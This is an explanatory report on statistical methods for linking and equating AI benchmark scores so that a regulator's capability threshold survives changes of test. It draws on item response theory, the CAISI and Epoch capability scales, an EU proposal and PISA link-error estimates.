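When two tests have no items in common, testers sometimes use background information in place of an anchor. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) examines this method for a national school-leaving exam, where the information includes school type and the student's score in another subject. The method assumes that students with the same background would have the same spread of scores in either group. If a regulator used training compute this way for AI models, distillation and better training methods would break the assumption.

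### Linking through individual items

The methods so far treat a test as a single total. Item response theory (IRT) starts from individual items and places their difficulty on the same scale as the ability of the test takers. Its basic equation gives the probability of a correct answer:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp[−D × a × (θ − b)])

θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a very weak test taker gets the item right, and D is a constant that sets the unit. If an item has a difficulty of 1, a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, and D is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance. If the guessing parameter is 0.2 instead, the first model's chance rises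 to 60%.

Software estimates abilities and item parameters together from a table of right and wrong answers, a step called calibration. The resulting scale has no natural zero, because adding 0.5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Separate calibrations therefore usually produce different scales. A common convention is to set the average ability of each group to zero. Suppose that, under that convention, three anchor items had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 when the 2027 models took them, and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 when the 2028 models did. If the items have not changed, the 2028 group is half a unit more able, and adding 0.5 to all the 2028 figures puts them on the 2027 scale. However, much the same pattern would appear if the anchor items had leaked.

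Testers can also calibrate both years' data in a single run, or use fixed-parameter calibration, in which they hold the old items' parameters at their existing values and estimate only the new items' parameters and the new test takers' abilities. The old items act as the anchor, which places the new ones directly on the existing scale. Moses describes a design that suits this method, in which each new form mixes items from an established pool with new ones, which then join the pool.

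IRT is attractive for a performance trigger because the legal line can be a value of θ. The regulator finds the ability at which a model would be expected to score 75 on the old test, then calculates the expected score on the new test at that ability. It can then keep replacing items without moving the line on the ability scale. But this relies on the strong assumptions that a single ability explains the answers, that the equation fits them, and that each item's parameters hold for every group that takes it. Lord's result also applies to IRT, because its conversions are generally curved and equity holds only approximately.

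### Why American schools did not get a common scale

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents suggested linking the tests that states already used, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether one scale could connect state tests, commercial tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The Council's 1999 report, *Uncommon Measures*, concluded that a single scale for the full range of tests was "not feasible", and that reducing the number of tests would not help much unless they were very similar.

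The committee accepted the arithmetic but objected that the linked scores would mislead people, because the tests differed in content, format, margin of error, purpose and the consequences attached to the results. The best earlier attempt was the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, which linked eight commercial reading tests using 21 samples of about 5,000 students each. Reading tests were fairly alike at the time, and the links were reasonably accurate, though they differed between racial groups. By the time the researchers released the results, the tests had changed and the study was obsolete.

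Links also became less accurate when a test began to carry consequences. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, as teaching moved closer to what the state tests measured. A link made in the first year would later have overstated students' NAEP scores. California dropped a plan to let school districts choose among linked commercial tests. Schools could have earned money for high scores, and many people feared that districts would pick whichever test best matched their curriculum.

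Links between tests predicted averages for large groups better than individual scores. North Carolina's link predicted statewide NAEP results with modest error, but researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, and they judged it unfit for individual scores. A study of four states found that a single student's linked score had a 95% confidence interval of almost two standard deviations, or nearly 20 points on the old test in the regulator's example. When Virginia changed tests in 1997, the old and new mathematics tests for one grade correlated at 0.81, close to the example's figure. Predictions matched the results well for the state as a whole but much less well for individual districts.

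An AI rule has to classify one model at a time, and the committee had the least confidence in links used for individuals.

### AI models as test takers

It is much easier to give several tests to an AI model than to a student. A regulator can run every model on both tests in full, and the models do not tire or carry memories from one session to the next unless someone has set them up to do so. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) therefore uses the models themselves as anchors between parts of a benchmark. Testers can rarely do this with people, because few will attempt every item.

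The main difficulty is the small number of models. A benchmark may have thousands of items, but often only tens or hundreds of separate models have results on it. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question many times makes its score more precise but does not add a test taker. The shortage is worst near a high cut score. If 30 models take both tests and 7% score above 75, the equipercentile line above that score depends on about two models.

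Many of those models are also related. Developers often make new models by training an existing one further, which is called fine-tuning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models that belonged to six family trees. If closely related models answer alike, those 21 provide less information about the items than 21 unrelated models would. Takayama and Shimizu assume that different models are independent when they calculate the uncertainty of their item parameters, and they warn that related models can violate this assumption.

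Models from unrelated companies also resemble one another. On one leaderboard, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The last finding is the most worrying for a frontier rule, because the models nearest the rule's threshold are the most likely to share blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those figures probably overstate the resemblance, since a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

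Finally, there is no population of AI models to sample at random. A school testing programme can define its population, such as all the students in one grade, and sample from it. Researchers who link AI benchmarks use whichever models have results, and that mix changes every month. If a leaderboard gains 200 fine-tuned versions of one small model, the group's average and standard deviation change on both tests, which can change the linked cut score. Even a careful sample of the available models may not represent the ones a rule is meant to cover. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and cautions that its estimates of item difficulty may not hold for larger frontier models.

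A regulator could publish a list of linking models in advance, limit each family to one or two entries and include enough models near the cut score. It would then have to justify the list, because a different one could put the line at 60 instead of 62.5.

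## How are AI benchmarks put on one scale?

A regulator that had to justify its choice of linking models would have some examples to follow. Since 2025, researchers in Europe and the United States have built several capability scales that summarize a model's results on many benchmarks in a single number. Only the European researchers designed theirs with a law in mind. Some groups start from a model's average score on each benchmark. Others use its answers to individual questions, because these allow a closer link between tests.

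### One curve for each benchmark

Most models have results on only some benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes up for the missing results by connecting benchmarks through models tested on several of them. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks.

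Their formula resembles item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope is how quickly scores climb as capability rises. Software then searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

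Many sets of values fit equally well because, as on an IRT scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. For example, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. To settle on one set, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

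A regulator could use these curves to move a cut score from one test to another. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical reference model of 2027, scored 62% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. The formula gives it a capability of about 2.24. If the replacement benchmark has a difficulty of 2.22 and the same slope, a model as capable as Alder should score about 51%.

The replacement's difficulty is the hardest number to estimate. Most models do badly on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve and are little help in finding where the steep part begins. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If the regulator estimated the difficulty at 2.28 instead of 2.22, it would set the new line at 48%, and the rule would cover models weaker than Alder.

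The single number predicts scores fairly well. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. But some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension of ability, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Adding coding tests to the pool would make a law based on this scale stricter for Claude models, and adding image tests would make it stricter for Gemini models.

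The pool also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. The method uses one average per benchmark, so a benchmark split into two similar halves counts twice, even though its questions are the same. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, covers 57 subjects, and entering each subject as its own benchmark would give the test about 57 times its normal weight. Splitting could also bring in new models, because the filter requires results on at least four benchmarks, and a model with only three would pass if one of them were split in two. Ho and colleagues would prefer to work from individual answers, but for many benchmarks nobody has published them.

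Testing conditions vary too. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way and took the other scores from outside sources, which often gave different models different tools and instructions. Educational testers would not call two scores equivalent if the testing conditions differed in these ways.

When a rule's reference point moves with the leading model, the scale is useful mainly for measuring progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. A rule that covered every model within twelve months of the leader would therefore have included models about twice as far behind it on the scale after that date, without any change to the rule's text.

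Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks and has separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Google DeepMind paid for the original research, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone. The index uses different units from the paper, and Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026. The paper's error bars showed how far a model's capability could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, so they weren't confidence intervals. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. These are improvements, but a statute that set its threshold at a particular index value would have to specify the version, or Epoch AI could move the threshold by improving its methods.

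### The American government's score

CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, works from individual tasks. It uses the simplest form of IRT, with one parameter per task:

P(solving the task) = σ(ability − difficulty)

This form has no guessing parameter and treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. When all the models attempt the same tasks, their ranking therefore depends only on how many they solve, after any weighting. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. A regulator might also like it because two models that solve the same number of tasks can't end up on opposite sides of the line.

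CAISI reports ability in points, like chess ratings, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. A gain of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 200 points higher has about a 75% chance, and a model 400 points higher has about a 90% chance.

In the version published on 1 May 2026, CAISI fitted the equation to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. This weighting limits the problem in the Epoch AI method, because splitting a mathematics benchmark would not raise the total weight of mathematics. But it also makes a benchmark count for more if it is the only one in its field.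 CAISI listed scores for nine benchmarks, with one in abstract reasoning and three in mathematics. If the score had used only those nine, the abstract reasoning benchmark would have had a fifth of the weight and each mathematics benchmark a fifteenth.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

The May report assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It also set a fixed limit on how much text a model could read and write during each software or cybersecurity task.

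| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
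| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All | CAISI score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, yet scored 199 points lower overall. Most of that gap came from three benchmarks on which it trailed by 14 to 17 points: the cybersecurity test, PortBench (in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language) and ARC-AGI-2 (a set of abstract reasoning puzzles). The last two were held-out tests, whose tasks the public can't see. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model overall, so it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task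 that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

One entry in the table, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, is partly an estimate. The model attempted only some of the cybersecurity tasks, so CAISI used IRT to estimate its score on all of them. A method based on benchmark averages could not have done this, because it doesn't account for which tasks are hard.

On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In its own technical report, DeepSeek reported that the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old, on benchmarks the company had chosen. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so it did not select them based on how DeepSeek scored. One of CAISI's charts shows only tests on which the model trailed American rivals, but the eight-month figure comes from the whole suite.

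The model may be weaker at the kinds of work in CAISI's suite, or DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it best. Either way, the model's apparent progress differed by six months depending on who chose the benchmarks. A rule with a twelve-month window would have covered the model on either set of tests, but a rule with a six-month window would have covered it only on DeepSeek's. In that case, the company's choice of tests would have brought it more regulation.

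CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar results and a similar price per unit of text. DeepSeek cost less on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Price does not affect the capability score, although a cheap model can reach many more users than an expensive one of equal ability.

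### What changed by July

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) uses the same equation for another Chinese open-weight model. It gives the unit as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points. A threefold increase for every 200 points would be ninefold over 400, so this is probably the same unit with less rounding.

The set of tests changed more. The overall score now used 15 benchmarks and no longer included abstract reasoning, which had made up a fifth of the weight in May. The cybersecurity tests now included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Six of the 15 were older benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. These don't appear among GLM-5.2's own results, but they still help to place earlier models and give the scale some continuity as newer tests are added.

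Suppose a law had set its threshold in May at GPT-5's score at the time. After July, that score would reflect a different mix of abilities, and CAISI would need to state its new equivalent. The law could instead name GPT-5 and use its latest score. GPT-5 would then stay at the threshold, but models that were good at abstract reasoning could still move relative to it.

CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cybersecurity. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On the cybersecurity scale, it matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. A rule with a five-month window would therefore cover GLM-5.2 if it used the cybersecurity scale, but not if it used the overall scale.

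The GLM-5.2 assessment also shows that scores depend on testing conditions. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave the model a special prompt from its developer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, because a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. A regulator would have to decide whether its threshold applies to what a model can do or to what the version on sale will do, and then test every model the same way.

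Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported only its cybersecurity ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 on CAISI's scale using only ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. IRT allows this because other models' results have already shown how hard those tasks are. Using one benchmark widens the confidence interval and makes the score depend on one kind of hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, give or take about one point. A different set-up or way of scoring might explain the change in GLM-5.2's score, but the change is about a third as large as the gap between the two models.

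Other analysts express results as time behind the leaders. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. These figures cover different models, dates and tests, so they don't contradict one another. They show that whether lags in months can be compared depends on the scale used to measure them, so a rule with a twelve-month tolerance would need to name its scale.

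### A formula for the EU's definition

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced" models, but gives no way to measure this. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest one in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and their views are not the Commission's. They leave open whether their method is a suitable legal tool for classifying models.

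Hobbhahn and colleagues propose six public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, GPQA-Diamond tests science, MATH-level-5 tests mathematics, and HumanEval uses short programming problems. The other two, parts of SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench, involve longer work with software tools. A benchmark should be widely accepted, cheap to run and not yet saturated. They suggest limits of about $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's time. They treat a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum.

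The worked example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models. It standardises the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, then applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first principal component, is the measure of general capability. With the original scores written as shares between 0 and 1, it equals 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

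The legal threshold is the score of a chosen reference model. The paper's example is GPT-4o, which scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the benchmarks. This gives a combined score of about 0.98 with these rounded weights and 0.99 with the exact ones. Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, including GPT-4o. Mistral Large scores 0.94 and would have reached it with two more points on GPQA-Diamond.

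To save money, the proposal stops testing weak models early. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. A model that passes then takes GPQA-Diamond and MATH-level-5, with suggested minimums of 40% and 45% respectively, before any of the expensive tests. All these percentages are illustrative.

The statistics add very little in this example. Once the scores are standardised, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, from 23% to 26%, and a plain average of the four percentages puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, with weights that officials could set, and think it loses very little. It would also be much easier to explain to a court.

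The data behind the example have serious faults, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. They also estimated a few missing scores from the others. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73% for hard mathematics, far above GPT-4o's 48%, which is almost certainly an error or one of those estimates. Because such entries affect the averages, spreads and weights in the formula, they affect every model's score.

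Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was. When they removed one benchmark at a time, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. At 0.91, about 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models change places. With two benchmarks removed, the worst result was 0.80, or about 53 pairs. They judge the method robust enough for practical purposes, which seems fair for an overall ranking. But lawmakers need to know which models would cross the legal threshold when the benchmarks change, and tau doesn't measure that. The first component accounts for only 69% of the variation in scores and the second for another 18%, so a score based on the first alone omits much of what distinguishes these models.

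The method does not link scores from one set of benchmarks to the next. Hobbhahn and colleagues want officials to review the benchmarks, threshold and test procedures every six months. New benchmarks would require a new analysis and new weights, so a score of 0.99 would no longer represent the same performance. Officials would instead find a new threshold that separates the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the best of the rest. This suits the Act's moving reference, but officials would first have to decide which models are the most advanced, which the formula was supposed to help them do.

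AI models improve so quickly that the updates are unavoidable. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered GPQA-Diamond clearly unsaturated in February 2025, when their example had GPT-4o scoring 44%. By May 2026, CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 96%.

### Keeping old questions as anchors

When testers add a benchmark and estimate everything again, the scores of old models can shift even though nobody has retested them. Fixed-parameter calibration avoids this, and *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI models.

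One method starts with a single dataset and uses a set of reference models to estimate each question's characteristics. It clusters similar questions and keeps the most typical question from each cluster as an anchor. When a second dataset is added, the method estimates the characteristics of its questions while keeping the first anchors fixed, then selects new anchors from that dataset. Later models answer only the anchor questions, and the software predicts their scores on each full dataset.

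They tried this on 395 models with six datasets from a public leaderboard, and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the errors stayed low as they added datasets. Anchors that most sharply separated strong models from weak ones did much worse than the typical ones because they covered too narrow a range of questions. This fits the testers' advice that an anchor should resemble a small version of the whole test.

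A regulator should read these results with some caution. Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order, using models that had already answered all of them, so they did not show that anchors from one year would work for much stronger models three years later. The anchors' advantage over simpler methods is also modest. On the leaderboard data, 100 randomly chosen questions per dataset gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full results, compared with 0.94 for the anchors. With 25 questions, the correlations were 0.82 for random questions and 0.88 for the anchors.

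Their version of IRT also gives each model several abilities instead of one. This allows for models with uneven strengths, but it makes a legal threshold harder to transfer to a new test. Two models with the same score on the old test can have different mixes of abilities and therefore different predicted scores on the new one, so no single new score corresponds to the old threshold. The regulator would first have to choose a weighted combination of abilities or datasets.

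*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* links scales through shared models instead of shared questions. Peiyu Li and colleagues divided each of five benchmarks into parts of at least 100 questions and estimated each part separately, so each part had its own scale. Because every model had answered every question, they could then align the scales by applying the linear linking formula to the models' abilities instead of their test scores.

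The project covered far more models than the others, between about 3,500 and 4,700 for each benchmark. It also included a more realistic test of whether estimates hold up over time. Li and colleagues estimated the properties of the questions in ARC, a science benchmark, from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used those estimates to measure the ability of 322 later models. At their strictest setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, about 50% higher than the 0.084 they found when they split the models at random. The old estimates still worked, but they were less accurate for newer models, which are the ones a frontier rule is meant to cover.

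Their form of IRT gives more credit for success on questions that separate models well. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one had solved more of the hard questions. These abilities may well be a better measure than the percentages. But if a rule covered only one of two models with the same percentage, that model's developer would want an explanation. A regulator that used CAISI's simpler equation on a common set of tasks would not have to explain such a difference.

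### Which of these is equating?

Li and colleagues come closest to meeting the full requirements for equating. They link parts of the same benchmark, which measure much the same ability under the same conditions, and their conversion works equally well in both directions. It meets the full requirements only if the parts are also equally reliable and different groups of models produce the same conversion. A regulator that replaces one benchmark with another has a harder problem, because the new benchmark will usually contain different tasks.

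| Scale | What it connects | Same ability? | Can a cut score be converted and back? | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Parts of one benchmark | Nearly | Yes | Close to equating |
| CAISI | Tasks from different benchmarks | No | Yes | Looser linking |
| Habba and colleagues | Different datasets, through fixed anchors | Only in part | Not to a single score | Prediction |
| Ho and colleagues | Averages on different benchmarks | No | Yes | Looser linking, with mixed testing conditions |
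| Hobbhahn and colleagues | Nothing across editions | No | No | Combined score |

CAISI's scale is a careful but looser kind of linking. Mathematics problems and cyberattacks require different abilities, so one scale can cover both only to the extent that models good at one tend to be good at the other. GLM-5.2 lags by six months overall but by four in cybersecurity, which shows that this tendency has limits. A scale for a single field would be more likely to measure one ability, and it would suit a law aimed at a particular danger.

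The next step for a regulator would be to combine CAISI's controlled testing with the fixed anchors of Habba and colleagues, which keep old scores unchanged as new tasks are added, but the number of models is an obstacle. On a mixed set of leaderboard tests, Habba and colleagues found that predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable only with about 100. CAISI had 35. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities of AI models may be lopsided or clustered, unlike those of the human test-takers for whom the standard IRT tools were developed. A regulator could reach 100 by adding older and smaller models, but these would reveal little about the hardest questions, which separate models near a frontier line.

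## How much error does linking add near the legal line?

Every score on a scale fitted to only 35 models has a margin of error, which grows each time the regulator changes tests. Errors from choosing items and fitting the scale mostly affect individual models, but an error in linking two versions of a test moves the legal line for all models.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical reference model, gets 62% on a benchmark of 400 items. It would probably get a slightly different percentage on another 400 items of the same kind, and this variation is called item-sampling error. If the items are independent, the score's standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. A benchmark four times as long would halve the standard error.

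Fitting error arises when software turns percentages into positions on a scale, because it has to estimate the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together from incomplete results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places 733 versions of AI models on a scale in a single fit, and a typical version has results on 17 benchmarks or similar measures. The median standard error of a version's position is 0.12, where 1 is the standard deviation of ability across the models with a listed price. A 95% interval would therefore extend about 0.24 either side of a typical version's score.

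Linking error comes from converting the old line into a score on the new test. The regulator estimates that conversion from a particular set of anchors, and a different set would have produced a different line. Testing the models again, or on more items, cannot correct this error, because the error is in the converted line.

### How large is the error in school tests?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years in a survey called PISA. It reuses some old items each time to keep the results on one scale. The OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices* defines the "link error" as the uncertainty, in score points, of comparing results over time. If the reused items kept exactly the same characteristics, the link error would be zero.

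Monseur and Berezner (2007), in *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education*, worked through the link between the reading tests of 2000 and 2003. The later test reused 28 of the earlier test's 138 items. Some of the 28 had become harder relative to the others, and some had become easier. The OECD's formula uses the spread of those changes:

link error = √(variance of the changes in difficulty ÷ number of anchor items)

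With a variance of 0.0475 and 28 items, the linking error is 0.041 on the scale of item difficulty, or 3.75 points on PISA's reporting scale, where the standard deviation among students is 100. Testing more students would not have reduced this error, because the number of students is not in the formula.

Monseur and Berezner think this figure is too low. The 28 items belonged to eight groups, each based on a shared text or other material. Items in the same group tended to shift together, so the test had fewer than 28 independent anchors. Accounting for the grouping raises the link error to 0.062, or about 5.6 points. An AI benchmark with twenty tasks from one software project would have the same weakness.

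An error of this size hardly matters for a single pupil, because the pupil's own score is so imprecise. Monseur and Berezner cite an earlier analysis of American data by Sheehan and Mislevy, who found that including linking error increased the standard error of an individual's change in score by about 2%. For the average of a large group, the increase was about 200%, and linking made up about 90% of the total error variance. A fall in nine-year-olds' average reading score had looked like three standard errors, but it was only one when the analysis included linking error.

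The law treats each AI model individually, but statistically a model can resemble one of those large groups. It can answer thousands of questions, compared with a few dozen for a pupil, so testers can measure its score on a given test quite precisely. The more precise that measurement is, the larger the share of the remaining error that comes from the link.

The OECD estimates in *Student performance in PISA 2025* that students of about 15 gain roughly 20 points in a year of school, so an error of 3.75 to 5.6 points is about a fifth to just over a quarter of a school year. Average mathematics scores fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025. Each pair of surveys has its own link error, but if the error for 2022–2025 were as large as the one for 2000–2003, it would by itself have a 95% margin of 7 to 11 points. The OECD would then struggle to tell whether scores had really fallen or linking error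 had produced the drop.

Other surveys left this uncertainty out of their published margins. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, reported a significant rise of 9 points for Cyprus between 1995 and 1999, then a significant fall of 17 points by 2003. Monseur and Berezner suggest that the cause could have been a real change in ability, a disruption such as a strike, or the choice of anchor items. A regulator that reported its margins this way could cover a model one year and exempt it the next, without being able to tell whether either decision reflected the model's capability.

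### What happens after several changes of test?

If the errors in successive links are independent, some will partly cancel. The total standard error is then the square root of the sum of their squares:

total link error = √(first error² + second error² + …)

Four links with an error of 3.75 points each give a total error of 7.5 points, and nine give 11.25. A school survey that runs every three years would take 27 years to accumulate nine links. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest reviews every six months for the EU, and a regulator that changed its benchmarks at every review would reach nine links in four and a half years.

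The square-root rule underestimates the total error if the individual errors tend to go in the same direction. For example, the method of Ho and colleagues probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, so a regulator that always adopted new benchmarks early could set each new line too low. If each of four changes set the line 3 points lower than it should, the final line would be 12 points too low, whereas independent errors of the same typical size would leave it about 6 points off.

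The regulator can skip part of the chain by keeping the old models and running them on each new test, which links the latest test directly to the first. This works until a new test is so hard that the old models all score close to zero and can't be told apart. The regulator then has to link through the tests in between.

### How good are the links between AI tests?

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two cases in which the same AI models had taken an old test and its successor. The first is the time horizon from METR, an AI evaluation organisation. It is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Costa had results for seven models on both version 1.0 of the measure and its revision, version 1.1.

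The revision from version 1.0 to version 1.1 seems to have widened the gaps between models' horizons. Costa plotted the new horizons against the old ones on logarithmic scales and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. The slope would have been 1 if the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same amount. At the estimated slope, a model with eight times another's horizon on version 1.0 would have about twelve times its horizon on version 1.1, with a range of 8.4 to 18 times across the interval. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

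A stretch like this can change which models a rule covers even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a rule applies to models with at least half the leader's horizon. A model with exactly half the leader's horizon on the old version would have about 43% of it on the new one, so the rule would no longer cover it. Costa used ordinary regression, which treats the old results as exact. Errors in those results usually flatten the slope, so the real stretch may be larger.

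Costa's second case is the change from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Six models had scores on both. The slope depended heavily on how Costa expressed the scores. It was 0.976 on a logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and 1.984 on a plain logarithmic scale.

These slopes are in different units, so the gap between them exaggerates how much the formulas disagree in practice. Some disagreement remains, however. Suppose all the formulas equate 80% on the old test with 55% on the new one, and the legal line is at 90% on the old test.

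| How the scores are expressed | Slope found by Costa | New line equivalent to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 | 73% |
| Probit (based on the bell curve) | 1.043 | 72% |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 | 69% |
| Plain percentage | 1.312 | 68% |

The same six models can therefore produce new lines five points apart, depending on the scale. Logit and probit scales suit percentages better because they account for the limits at 0 and 100, but Costa cautions that this does not make either one the only correct choice. MMLU-Pro also requires different reasoning, so part of the disagreement may not come from the choice of scale.

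Both studies used so few common models that they would miss all but large distortions. Costa calculated that a slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for either study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The logit slope of 0.976 is close to 1, but the study had only about a 6% chance of detecting a departure that small. To detect a departure of 10%, Costa estimates that testers would need 31 common models for the METR link and 23 for MMLU, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing models from across the whole old range of scores could reduce those numbers considerably.

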